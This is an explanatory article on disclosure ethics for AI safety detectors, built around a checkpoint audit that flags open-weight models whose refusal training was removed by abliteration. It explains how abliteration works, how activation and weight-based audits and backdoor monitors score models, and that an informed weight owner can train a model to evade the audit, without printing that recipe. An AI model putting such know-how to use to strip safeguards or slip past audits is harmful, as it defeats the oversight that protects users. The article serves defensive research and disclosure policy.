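# Responsible disclosure when a detection method reveals how to evade it

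## What is a detection paper that also contains an attack?

A detection paper in AI safety proposes a test for some fault in an AI model. The fault considered here is missing safety training, where someone has altered a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The test should catch the altered copy before anyone uses it. Some detection papers also contain an attack, in which the researchers alter a model to evade their own test and find that the test misses it. Readers of such a paper get a tool for defence and also learn that it fails against people who know how it works.

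Computer security has had conventions for publishing flaws for about thirty years. These conventions, called responsible disclosure or, more often now, coordinated disclosure, assume that somebody can repair the flaw. When a detection paper also contains an attack, there may be no such person to notify.

### Models that anyone can download

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A checkpoint is one saved set of those numbers, which people can upload to or download from a repository such as Hugging Face. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though most come without the training data or the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

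Before release, developers usually give a model a last round of training to limit harmful behaviour. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for things like help with a weapon. Abliteration is an edit to the model's weights that stops it from refusing harmful requests. It suppresses the patterns associated with refusal in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Further training on unsuitable examples can have the same effect.

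Such models are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and counted 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. Other people had compressed and repackaged these into 8,164 further copies that run on consumer hardware, an average of about 2.4 per original. A language model sorted the repositories into categories, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also puts the number of text models with disabled safeguards in the thousands.

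Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and circulate. A company that hosts a model can also roll out a fix to every user, whereas Tse and colleagues note that a corrected open-weight release helps only where downstream developers adopt it. Someone who deliberately removed the model's refusals will not adopt it. Deleting the offending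 upload does not help much either, since 10a Labs found repackaged copies in other accounts, in other formats and in registries that no single provider controls.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A platform or company that cannot recall bad copies might still want to recognise them. A checkpoint audit inspects a model's weights or internal activations for signs of tampering before the model is deployed. Like most detectors, it produces a score, which should be high for tampered checkpoints and low for clean ones. Someone must then pick a threshold, and the audit flags every checkpoint that scores above it and passes the rest.

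Take nine checkpoints. Someone has tampered with four of them, and these score 9, 8, 6 and 3. The five clean ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so whoever sets it has to trade one kind of error against the other:

| Threshold | Tampered checkpoints flagged | True-positive rate | Clean checkpoints flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
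| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The true-positive rate is the share of tampered checkpoints that the audit flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly picked tampered checkpoint scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. Among the tampered scores, the 9 and the 8 are each higher than all five clean scores, the 6 is higher than four, and the 3 is higher than three, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and the maximum is 1, for perfect separation.

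*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 on 57 abliterated and 37 benign checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 0.11 on model families that were not used to set the threshold. Suppose a repository receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are abliterated, and its audit catches 90 of those. At that false-positive rate, it would also flag 1,089 of the 9,900 clean uploads, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. A reviewer could use a detector of this quality to decide which uploads to check first, but a platform could hardly delete files based on its flags alone.

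### Errors and evasions

White-box access means full access to a model's weights and internals. Someone with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs. Companies that host a model commonly filter its outputs, but these filters score each answer as it appears and don't assess the checkpoint that produced it, so a checkpoint audit needs white-box access. When a model's weights are open, everyone has that access. Someone tampering with the model can therefore inspect it as closely as an auditor can, and can also study the audit once it is public.

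So readers need to know which kind of tampering a detector's error rates cover. In ordinary tampering, someone removes a model's refusals without considering any detector. Detection-aware evasion means using knowledge of a particular detector to alter a model so that the detector passes it. Hurtado measured his AUROC on abliterated checkpoints that were already public, and as far as anyone knows, their makers were not trying to evade his audit. The figure is therefore little evidence of how well the audit would catch someone who was. In a separate test, he found that a white-box owner who knew the audit could get an unsafe checkpoint past it.

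An easy procedure for evading a detector deserves separate treatment from the detector's individual misses. Everyone expects a spam filter, for example, to miss some messages. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that reporting one missed message, or even thousands, is of limited use to the vendor, who will just add them to the training data. A report that lays out an easy way to get past the filter is valuable to the vendor, but also to spammers.

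A detection paper that also contains an attack is dual-use research, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. Oversight of "dual-use research of concern" began in the life sciences, to manage work that could be used for biological warfare. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe its later extension to AI in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They also see a limit to the parallel, since the cost of setting up a biological laboratory keeps most people out, while an off-the-shelf language model costs very little to run and copy.

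### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers face the dual-use problem every time they find a flaw in a product, and they have a settled procedure for handling it. *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, part of a guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the roles involved. The finder identifies the flaw and usually reports it as well. The vendor created or maintains the affected product and can change it. The deployer uses the product and must install the repair. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC itself, that passes reports between finders and vendors when there are several of them or when they cannot reach each other. One organisation may hold more than one role, as when a cloud company is both vendor and deployer, which is often the case.

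Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an office router's software. The steps that follow are slightly simplified from CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

1. The researcher finds the flaw and establishes that it is real.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the router's manufacturer, or to a coordinator if the manufacturer does not answer. The recipient checks the report and ranks it against others.
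3. The manufacturer develops and tests a fix, normally a software patch.
4. Meanwhile both sides keep quiet. This agreed delay between private notice and publication is the embargo, and it runs alongside the repair work.
5. They publish the flaw together with its remedy, and the offices that own the router install the patch.

National agencies still recommend essentially this. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They advise vendors to acknowledge a report within a fixed time, such as two or three business days, to let the finder check the fix, and to publish an advisory that names the affected versions, the root cause and the remedy. They also advise against fixing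 a flaw without disclosing it, because customers are much less likely to install a patch if they haven't been told why they need it.

The embargo is the contentious part. Its defenders say that attacks become much more likely once the details are out, so customers should have a patch first. But CISA and its partners warn that attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants tends to leak. Embargoes therefore have limits. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it may publish earlier or later in special circumstances, such as when attacks have already begun. Embargoes also depend on the goodwill of finders, who wait because they expect a repair. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which covers the US government's own systems, reminds agencies that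 anyone with information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time, without notice.

The procedure used to be called "responsible disclosure". The rival approach was full disclosure, in which the finder publishes every detail at once to make vendors hurry. Vendors mostly preferred responsible disclosure and finders were divided, according to Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). In July 2010, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the old name with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" and presented the change as a way out of an endless quarrel. Part of the trouble was that "responsible" implied that every other way of disclosing was irresponsible, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Disclosure Philosophy Rethought* (2010), and the new name also emphasized cooperation. The drafters of the international standard on the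 subject had already removed "Responsible" from its title that April, as Microsoft's *Listening on all ports* records. The procedure itself hardly changed, and the old phrase still appears in the 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners.

"Coordinated" disclosure is the better description when there are two parties to coordinate. It fits less well when the finder has no one to coordinate with, and the older question of what a responsible person would do then applies again.

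### When there is no vendor

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content; the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms. When a researcher jailbreaks a hosted model, the case fits the disclosure procedure reasonably well. The vendor, which is the company that runs the model, can retrain it, add a filter, search its logs for the prompt or restore an earlier version. Any change reaches all users because they all use the model through the vendor's servers. The repair may not be straightforward. Cattell and colleagues observe that fixing a machine-learning system can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that such systems often have no sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Even so, a month's notice gives the vendor a month to work on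 a repair.

An evasion of a published detection method fits this process poorly from the second step on. The method's author is often the one who found the flaw, so they would be reporting it privately to themselves. The original model's developer released it with its refusals intact and cannot change the altered copies. Whoever makes copies that evade detection is the adversary. If no platform has adopted the audit, there is no deployer to warn either. The fix, if one exists, would be a better detector, which would take an uncertain amount of time to develop. An embargo that ends without a fix only delays publication, and in the meantime others may start to rely on a test that its author knows is weak.

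Some cases fall in between. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's commercial malware detector, so there was a vendor with a product to repair. Cattell and colleagues report that the finding received a Vulnerability Note from CERT but no entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Even with a vendor, then, an evaded detector fit the existing system poorly. Conversely, if a repository began to run a published audit on every upload, it would become a deployer, with a threshold it could change and a process it could suspend, and much of the ordinary procedure would apply again.

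### Three decisions for the author

Without a vendor to negotiate with, the author has to settle alone what the usual procedure would settle jointly.

An author has to decide whether to publish the recipe, which is a written procedure detailed enough for a competent reader to reproduce the attack, and the evaded weights, which are an unsafe checkpoint altered so that the detector passes it. The author can publish both, either, or neither, or can choose gated access, which means releasing the material only to approved applicants under stated terms. The choice depends largely on marginal uplift, which is what a publication adds to an attacker's ability beyond what was already available. Thousands of uncensored models can already be downloaded, so one more unsafe checkpoint adds little in itself. A checkpoint that has also passed an audit could add more, but only if somebody trusts the audit.

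The author must also decide what to report. To show that a checkpoint that evades detection is unsafe, someone has to send it harmful requests and see whether it complies, and its answers may be too harmful to publish. Many authors would therefore publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of harmful requests answered. Readers then have to trust that the answers were harmful and that the author counted them correctly.

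Researchers must also decide whom to tell, and when. They could notify the developer of the original model, the repository that hosts the copies, a coordinator, other researchers who build detectors, any company known to use the method, or an AI reporting system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve such systems. Researchers who keep the recipe out of the paper still have to decide whether to share it with the people they notify privately, since a warning without it may be too vague to act on.

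## How did one checkpoint audit handle the attack on itself?

Gabriel Hurtado, who works at Moonsong Labs, published *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* in July 2026. The company develops AI and blockchain products, according to its job advertisement *Principal AI Engineer*. Hurtado's audit recognises uncensored models fairly well among checkpoints that are already public. He then attacked the audit himself, so he had to make all three decisions described above.

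### Two signals

The audit compares each suspect checkpoint with a reference, normally the original model that someone altered to produce it. It takes one measurement from the two models' activations and another from their weights.

The activation measurement shows how much of the refusal mechanism is left. Hurtado collected 500 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request that begins with the same verb and covers a similar topic, so that the two differ mainly in whether a model ought to refuse. He runs the pairs through the reference, averages the activations for the harmful and harmless requests separately, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction in activation space that corresponds to refusal. Harmful requests lie further along this direction than harmless ones, and the distance between the two groups is the refusal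 gap. He then measures the gap in the suspect checkpoint along the same direction. If the gap is 10 in the reference and 9 in the suspect, the refusal mechanism is probably intact. If the suspect's gap is only 1, someone has probably removed the mechanism.

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) had announced a scanner based on a similar idea that April. AMS, the Activation-based Model Scanner, measures in standard deviations how cleanly a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content. In Google's tests, ordinary instruction-tuned models scored between 3.8 and 8.4, and uncensored variants between 1.1 and 1.3. The paper on AMS, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), makes more cautious claims than the announcement. In cross-validation, AMS classified 10 of 14 models correctly. Its score explained only about 30% of the variation in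 how often the models complied with harmful requests, and it missed one fine-tuned model that complied 97% of the time. Given these results, an audit based on activations alone seems unreliable.

Hurtado's second measurement needs no prompts. He takes the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's and calculates how much of it is concentrated in a single direction. Abliteration is a narrow edit aimed at one behaviour, so its changes tend to be concentrated, whereas ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) usually spreads its changes more widely. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had already shown that the strongest directions in such a difference correspond to behaviours that a model acquired in fine-tuning. They were looking for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's safeguards. Their monitor flagged between 93% and 100%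 of the outputs that followed a trigger, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Without the original model, detection was perfect for some models but close to chance for others, so the method evidently depends heavily on having a reference for comparison.

Hurtado's refusal gap is specific to refusals but misses many uncensored checkpoints. The weight measurement catches most of them, but it also responds to concentrated changes that are unrelated to refusals or that strengthen them. For example, Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again. The retrained model still received the maximum weight score, even though it refused every harmful request in the test, compared with 12% for a control without the extra training.

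He combines the two by converting each into a number of standard deviations above or below average, with higher meaning more suspicious, and adding them. In an invented example, a merge, which blends the weights of several models, scores +1.5 on weights because the blending produced a concentrated change, but −1 on the refusal gap because it refuses as reliably as ever, for a total of 0.5. An abliterated checkpoint scores +2 on weights and 0 on the gap, for a total of 2. A threshold of 1 on the total flags only the abliterated checkpoint, while the same threshold on weights alone would flag both.

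### What the audit caught and missed

Hurtado's registry lists 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's models. His main results cover 94 of them, 57 uncensored and 37 clean. He ran everything on one workstation, which limited how many he could score, and he says he did not select checkpoints by their results. He also left out 14 that were labeled uncensored but still refused.

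To check which checkpoints were really uncensored, he sent them harmful requests and classified the answers with a guard model, a language model trained to judge safety. He had stored the answers from 59 checkpoints, and he ran a second guard from a different model family on those. The two guards' labels matched for 55. In three of the four mismatches, the checkpoint had complied, but the second guard did not classify its answers as harmful. The labels therefore look fairly robust, but they would miss a checkpoint that someone had tampered with if it still refused when tested.

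The combined score has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the refusal gap and 0.90 for the weight measurement. Pairing each of the 57 uncensored checkpoints with each of the 37 clean ones gives 2,109 pairs. The combined score ranks about 105 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 337 for the refusal gap and 211 for the weight measurement. When Hurtado tried each measurement with its own threshold, the refusal gap flagged 63% of the uncensored checkpoints and 14% of the clean ones, and the weight measurement flagged 90% of the uncensored checkpoints and 22% of the clean ones.

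For the combined score, Hurtado chose the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the earlier example with nine checkpoints, this rule would pick 2.5, where the difference is 100 − 40 = 60 percentage points. A threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data, so he chose it using all but one of the model families, tested it on the family he had left out, and repeated this for each family.

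The audit's balanced accuracy in this test, the average of the share of uncensored checkpoints it flagged and the share of clean ones it passed, was 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. It missed 4 of the 57 uncensored checkpoints, and its false-positive rate was the 0.11 given earlier. Those two figures imply a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so the 0.89 may be an average across families. The score also depends on having a population of other checkpoints to standardise against, and a variant without one reached only 0.82.

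The false-positive rate is the least certain of these numbers. With 37 clean checkpoints, a rate of 0.11 is about four mistakes, and one more would raise it by almost three percentage points. When Hurtado set the threshold on the full set, the audit wrongly flagged five clean checkpoints: three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. He concludes that the errors concentrate in merges. That is plausible given how merging changes weights, but two cases are weak evidence. The clean set also contained no models whose makers had strengthened their refusals. Judging by the model he retrained to refuse, the audit would probably flag some of those too.

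Hurtado therefore recommends the audit for triage. The audit reports both component scores along with the flag so that a person can examine a doubtful checkpoint, and a false positive should lead only to a manual review. Neither the audit nor AMS is accurate enough to block unsafe models automatically before they reach production, which is the more ambitious use Google suggests for AMS.

These figures cover only ordinary tampering. Hurtado also trained one small model until it evaded the detector while remaining unsafe, and he does not claim that the audit is tamper-proof.

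### Why the reference must come from its publisher

Both measurements are comparisons with a reference, so a false reference undermines both. If a platform accepts whatever base model an uploader names, the person under suspicion chooses the reference. Hurtado's remedy is attestation, meaning verifiable evidence of where the weights came from. He advises platforms to obtain the reference through a channel that ties it to its original publisher, and to reject any reference that an uploader supplies. A false reference would then fail a visible check. He thinks the whole audit depends more on attestation than on the score. He also proposes running the refusal test on the reference itself, though he has not tried this.

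Publishers can provide this evidence by signing their models. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. In the signing format that NVIDIA describes, the publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and puts one digital signature on the whole bundle. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them on NGC, its model catalogue. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped create the format and has worked with Google's Kaggle on signing models automatically when their authors upload them.

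Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that someone who has planted a backdoor in a model can sign the result just as validly as an honest publisher can. A platform therefore has to know whose signature to expect, which requires knowing which model a checkpoint descends from, and uploaders often don't say. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model. Some of the rest are original models with no base to name, so the share that left one out is below 70% by an unknown amount. When an uploader does name a base model, the platform has only the uploader's word for it.

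Liu and Tsai focus mainly on quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on ordinary hardware. A publisher signs the full-precision weights, but many users run a quantised copy made by someone else. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies, and none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly from its source. This is partly due to poor record-keeping, since Liu and Tsai could reproduce seven of eight files bit for bit after working out the missing settings for four repositories.

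So a platform could attest the reference, audit and pass a full-precision checkpoint, and still know little about the smaller, quantised copies that people run. It could audit those copies directly, but Hurtado's clean set contained no quantised models, so his false-positive rate may not apply to them. Google reports that quantisation shifts the separation measured by AMS by less than 5%. This is encouraging for the refusal gap, which works in a similar way, but the result doesn't cover the weight measurement.

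### What Hurtado released and withheld

Hurtado had to make a separate decision about each thing that his experiments produced.

| Material | Decision |
|---|---|
| Abliterated checkpoints that he made | Withheld |
| Evaded weights | Withheld |
| Raw answers to harmful requests | Withheld |
| How often models gave unsafe answers or refused | Reported as aggregate rates |
| Procedure for running the audit | Printed in an appendix |
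| Training recipe for the evasion | Printed in an appendix |
| Audit code and list of checkpoints | Offered on request, with a public release planned |

Hurtado needed the harmful answers only to find out whether each model still refused, so he reports the share of answers that the guard judged unsafe and the share that contained a refusal, and prints none of the text. Each rate comes from a limited number of prompts, so readers also need to know its margin of error. He took all the requests from benchmarks that were already public, and all the checkpoints in the registry from open repositories. Since the work involved no human subjects or personal data, he says it needed no ethics board review.

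Hurtado's list records each checkpoint's repository, exact version, model family, labels and scan date, and whether he included it in the results. Another researcher could use the list to run the audit on the same files and see where their results differ from his, but they would have to ask him for it. In August 2026, the public code page of Moonsong Labs showed mostly blockchain software and no sign of the audit, but Hurtado may have planned to release the code elsewhere.

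The paper is inconsistent about the recipe for evading the audit. Its main text offers the recipe on request, which would be a loose form of gated access, with Hurtado deciding who receives it. The ethics appendix says the paper already contains the recipe, and it does. Perhaps the offer was left over from an earlier draft. Because the recipe is in the published paper, Hurtado can't choose who reads it or recall the copies people have downloaded. The recipe is also easier to get than the audit code, which a defender has to request from Hurtado or rebuild from his description.

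### How he justified these choices

Hurtado gives his reasons in a paragraph of the ethics appendix. They amount to four premises:

1. The recipe is new. It takes the detector into account, and ordinary fine-tuning does not open the same hole. The prevalence of abliterated models is therefore no excuse for publishing it.
2. The attack requires white-box control of a checkpoint that the attacker already holds.
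3. The defensive value of a reproducible audit and a documented failure exceeds the marginal uplift to attackers.
4. The attack changes weights that their owner already controls, and it targets a class of defences, not the users of a deployed model. It therefore exposes no third-party vendor's users.

In the first premise, Hurtado concedes that the prevalence of uncensored models is not a defence, since ordinary abliteration does not involve getting past an audit.

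The case for publication depends mainly on the second and third premises. The second is meant to show that the uplift is small, because the attack gives nobody new access to a model. The third is a comparison of that uplift with two benefits to defenders, a reproducible audit and a warning about where it fails. Hurtado says he prints the recipe for reproducibility.

He concludes from the fourth premise that he has no duty of coordinated disclosure, unlike someone who finds a jailbreak against a hosted model. This assumes that no company's users were relying on a detector of this kind. The ethics appendix does not mention notifying anyone before publication. It also gives no separate reason for withholding the evaded weights. How much withholding them helps depends on how easily a reader could make new ones from the recipe.

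## Should a detection paper publish how its detector fails?

Hurtado printed the full procedure for evading his own audit, but he could have published less. A paper can report that an evasion worked without explaining how to do it, or briefly mention a weakness without testing it. The arguments for openness and restraint are more compatible than they seem, because people who favor openness mostly want readers to learn that a detector fails, while people who favor restraint mostly worry about details that would let a reader make it fail.

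### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for secure military communication. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design, as long as the key stays secret. If a key leaks, its owner can pick another, but a leaked design may mean replacing every machine that uses it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used".

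A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's advice without publishing anything. Hiding a well-built system may make it somewhat harder to attack, as Hall, Mundahl and Park concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), their account of how computer security came to favour openness. They object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and someone else may find it. Publishing the flaw pushes the designer to repair it and teaches other designers what to avoid.

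Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally expect graded disclosure, in which some people find out before others and the public finds out eventually. These researchers also expect a paper about an attack to offer something more, such as a mitigation. Hall and colleagues do not conclude that everything should be published at once.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems, turned Kerckhoffs's principle into a rule for testing defences. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, such as a slightly altered photograph that a classifier mislabels. They proposed many defences that others soon broke, because the original tests had been wrong or incomplete. In response, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described attempting an adaptive attack as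 "a necessary component of any defense proposal". An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) developed the rule into a checklist. Authors should state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They should then try as hard as they can to defeat their own defence. Random testing reveals little about the worst case, because a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker looks for that failure directly.

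Under this rule, Carlini and colleagues still accept a secret if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. A platform that runs a checkpoint audit might likewise keep its test prompts private and replace them if they leaked, though this would help only if an attacker's own prompts were a poor substitute. A measurement computed directly from two public sets of weights has no comparable part that could be kept secret.

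Under the checklist, authors should also release their code and models and describe their attacks with all the settings. Taken literally, this includes the instructions for evading a detector. But Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, and their examples come largely from image classification. Their demand for a test against an informed attacker applies to a checkpoint audit with little change. The demand for every setting is harder to apply, because a successful attack on an audit produces an unsafe language model that looks safe.

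Researchers have had to restate, for language models, the basic rule that a defence should be tested against attackers who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that most defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks are no longer tested against strong adaptive attackers, and that evaluation is therefore worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the same line of work and cautions that even an evaluation with an adaptive attack can be wrong, because a defence's measured benefit may also depend on what text the evaluators let it read. An author who has attacked their own detector has therefore met only one of the conditions for a sound test.

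### What a platform risks by not knowing

In the earlier example, a repository receives 10,000 uploads, 100 of them abliterated, and its audit catches 90 of those 100. If 20 of the 100 uploaders learn an evasion that always works, and the audit still catches 90% of the other 80, it flags 72 unsafe checkpoints and passes 28. If the audit's author kept quiet about the evasion, the repository would rely on the published error rate and assume it had missed about ten.

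The extra misses are also worse than the ordinary ones, since they come from people who cared enough about getting past the audit to study it. If the repository labels everything the audit clears as "passed", their uploads get that label too. A company choosing a model for its product might then skip its own safety tests because of the label.

If the repository had known this, it could have left the label off, or sent harmful requests to any checkpoint that many people were about to use. Hall and colleagues use the term "negative guarantee" for a statement of what a system does not protect against. Users can learn from it where a tool is risky and where they shouldn't use it at all. Hall and colleagues see less AI research on negative guarantees than on positive ones, and they want readers who think of a new threat to be able to check quickly whether a system covers it.

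An author who writes such a guarantee for a checkpoint audit has to say that an informed owner of the weights can evade the audit, and preferably how much effort that takes. The repository can act on this information without the evasion recipe, but it would need the recipe, or examples made with it, to check whether a repair to the audit works.

### The detection dilemma

Deepfake researchers faced the same problem some years earlier. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consider tools for detecting synthetic images, videos and recordings. The dilemma is that the more accessible such a detector becomes, the more easily people can circumvent it. They developed their account with ten people from the media, civil society and industry, in three hour-long workshops followed by a review period, so it rests more on informed judgement than on measurement.

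They sort adversaries by their skill at avoiding detection. A novel actor can invent a method of evasion, which may take a researcher's knowledge or a state's resources. A determined actor can probe a detector and assemble tools from other people's work. A consumer actor can only use a finished app. Knowledge can pass from one level to the next. In one of their invented scenarios, a well-meaning researcher publishes a system that defeats all the public detectors, and a student builds the code into a free video editor to make funny clips. A propagandist and a school bully can then evade detection without understanding how the method works. So even if only experts read a paper, non-experts may end up using its method.

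They also distinguish five levels of exposure for a detector:

- **Public trained model.** Anyone can download the working detector. Determined adversaries can then hide whatever it looks for.
- **Open queries.** Anyone can submit as much material as they like and see the verdict. If a detector catches 99.9% of variations on a fake, an adversary needs about 1,000 tries on average to get one through.
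- **Public description without the trained weights.** An adversary has to rebuild the detector first, which takes data, computing power and skill.
- **Controlled access.** Approved users send material to a detector that its owner runs, and the owner can limit or withdraw their access.
- **Private use.** One organisation keeps the detector to itself and reveals neither its verdicts nor its existence.

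The third level protects a deepfake detector because training one takes substantial resources. It would protect Hurtado's audit much less, because the audit is so easy to rebuild that a full description exposes nearly as much as the working code.

Keeping a detector secret does not make it more accurate. In a deepfake detection contest that Facebook funded in 2020, one competitor's detector was about 83% accurate on videos that Facebook had made for the contest but about 57% accurate on videos from real users. The best detector on the users' videos was about 65% accurate, while random guessing would give 50%. Nobody had made those videos to evade the detectors. A secret detector may therefore fail on ordinary new material, and outsiders have no chance to point this out.

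Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no single approach is best. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing enough to keep research going and equip defenders, but less than full publication. Under their proposal, a few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors, and vetted groups of journalists and campaigners would get limited use of weaker ones. Access would be unequal, because poorer countries may have no organisation that can do the vetting. The researchers weigh this inequality against the possibility that unrestricted access would leave everybody with detectors that no longer work.

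Supporters of secrecy also accuse some of their opponents of ignoring the history of fraud prevention, which often depends on a period of secrecy. A bank that published its rules for spotting stolen cards would soon have to write new ones. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) makes a more theoretical version of this objection. Modern definitions of security let attackers query a system freely and adapt, but don't let the system query the attackers. Defenders who accept this asymmetry may be giving up an advantage unnecessarily.

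Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. Mathematicians know how to build ciphers that meet this standard, but nobody has shown that checkpoint audits can meet it. If every audit can be beaten by someone who knows how it works, following the principle strictly would mean using none of them, including those that catch most ordinary tampering. A test that works only until people study it can still be useful for triage, provided that its users know about this limitation.

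### Weighing a single disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest asking case by case whether publishing a given piece of knowledge would help attackers more than defenders. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so the answer is only one input to the decision.

Two factors determine how much attackers gain. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept "another group would soon have published the same result" as a reason to publish, since every group could say it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The second factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge. This depends on whether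 they read and understand the paper, whether it contains everything they need, and how easily defensive knowledge turns into offensive knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detector's design, which can show people how to avoid the detector.

How much defenders gain depends on the same two factors and on three more: how many people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

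Two hypothetical detectors of abliterated checkpoints show how the factors work. Twenty repositories use each one, and a researcher has found a recipe for evading each. The first is a trained classifier, which its maintainer can retrain in a day to catch the evasive checkpoints, given a few hundred examples. The second calculates a fixed property of the weights, and nobody knows of another property that would reveal abliteration.

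| Factor | Detector that its maintainer can retrain | Detector that nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the recipe anyway? | Perhaps, but their version stops working after the next retraining | Perhaps, and their version keeps working as it spreads |
| Can attackers apply it? | Those who can train models can, but they must find a new evasion after each update | Those who can train models can, and they can pass the results to people who cannot |
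| Would defenders learn of the problem anyway? | Probably late, because evaded uploads pass unnoticed | Equally late, so a warning is valuable |
| Can defenders apply the recipe? | Yes, to make the examples that retraining requires | Mainly to confirm that they should rely on the detector less |
| Will more people look for a solution? | One maintainer may be enough | Publication may attract researchers, with no promise of success |
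| Does an effective solution exist? | Yes, until someone adapts to the new version | None is known |
| How hard is it to spread? | Twenty repositories install an update | Twenty repositories must find and adopt another kind of test |

For the first detector, the evasion recipe is useful to the maintainer and soon stops being useful to attackers. The author can treat it much like a software flaw by sending it to the maintainer, waiting for the retrained version and then publishing. For the second, defenders get most of the benefit from a warning that the detector can be evaded, while the recipe stays useful to attackers indefinitely. The case for publishing that recipe is weaker, and rests mainly on the hope that it will help somebody invent a replacement.

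Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news articles and to help detect them. When the researchers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Even if retraining is easy, then, it is only a defence if somebody supplies the examples. An author who withholds both an evasion method and all the examples made with it may leave the detector's maintainer unable to retrain.

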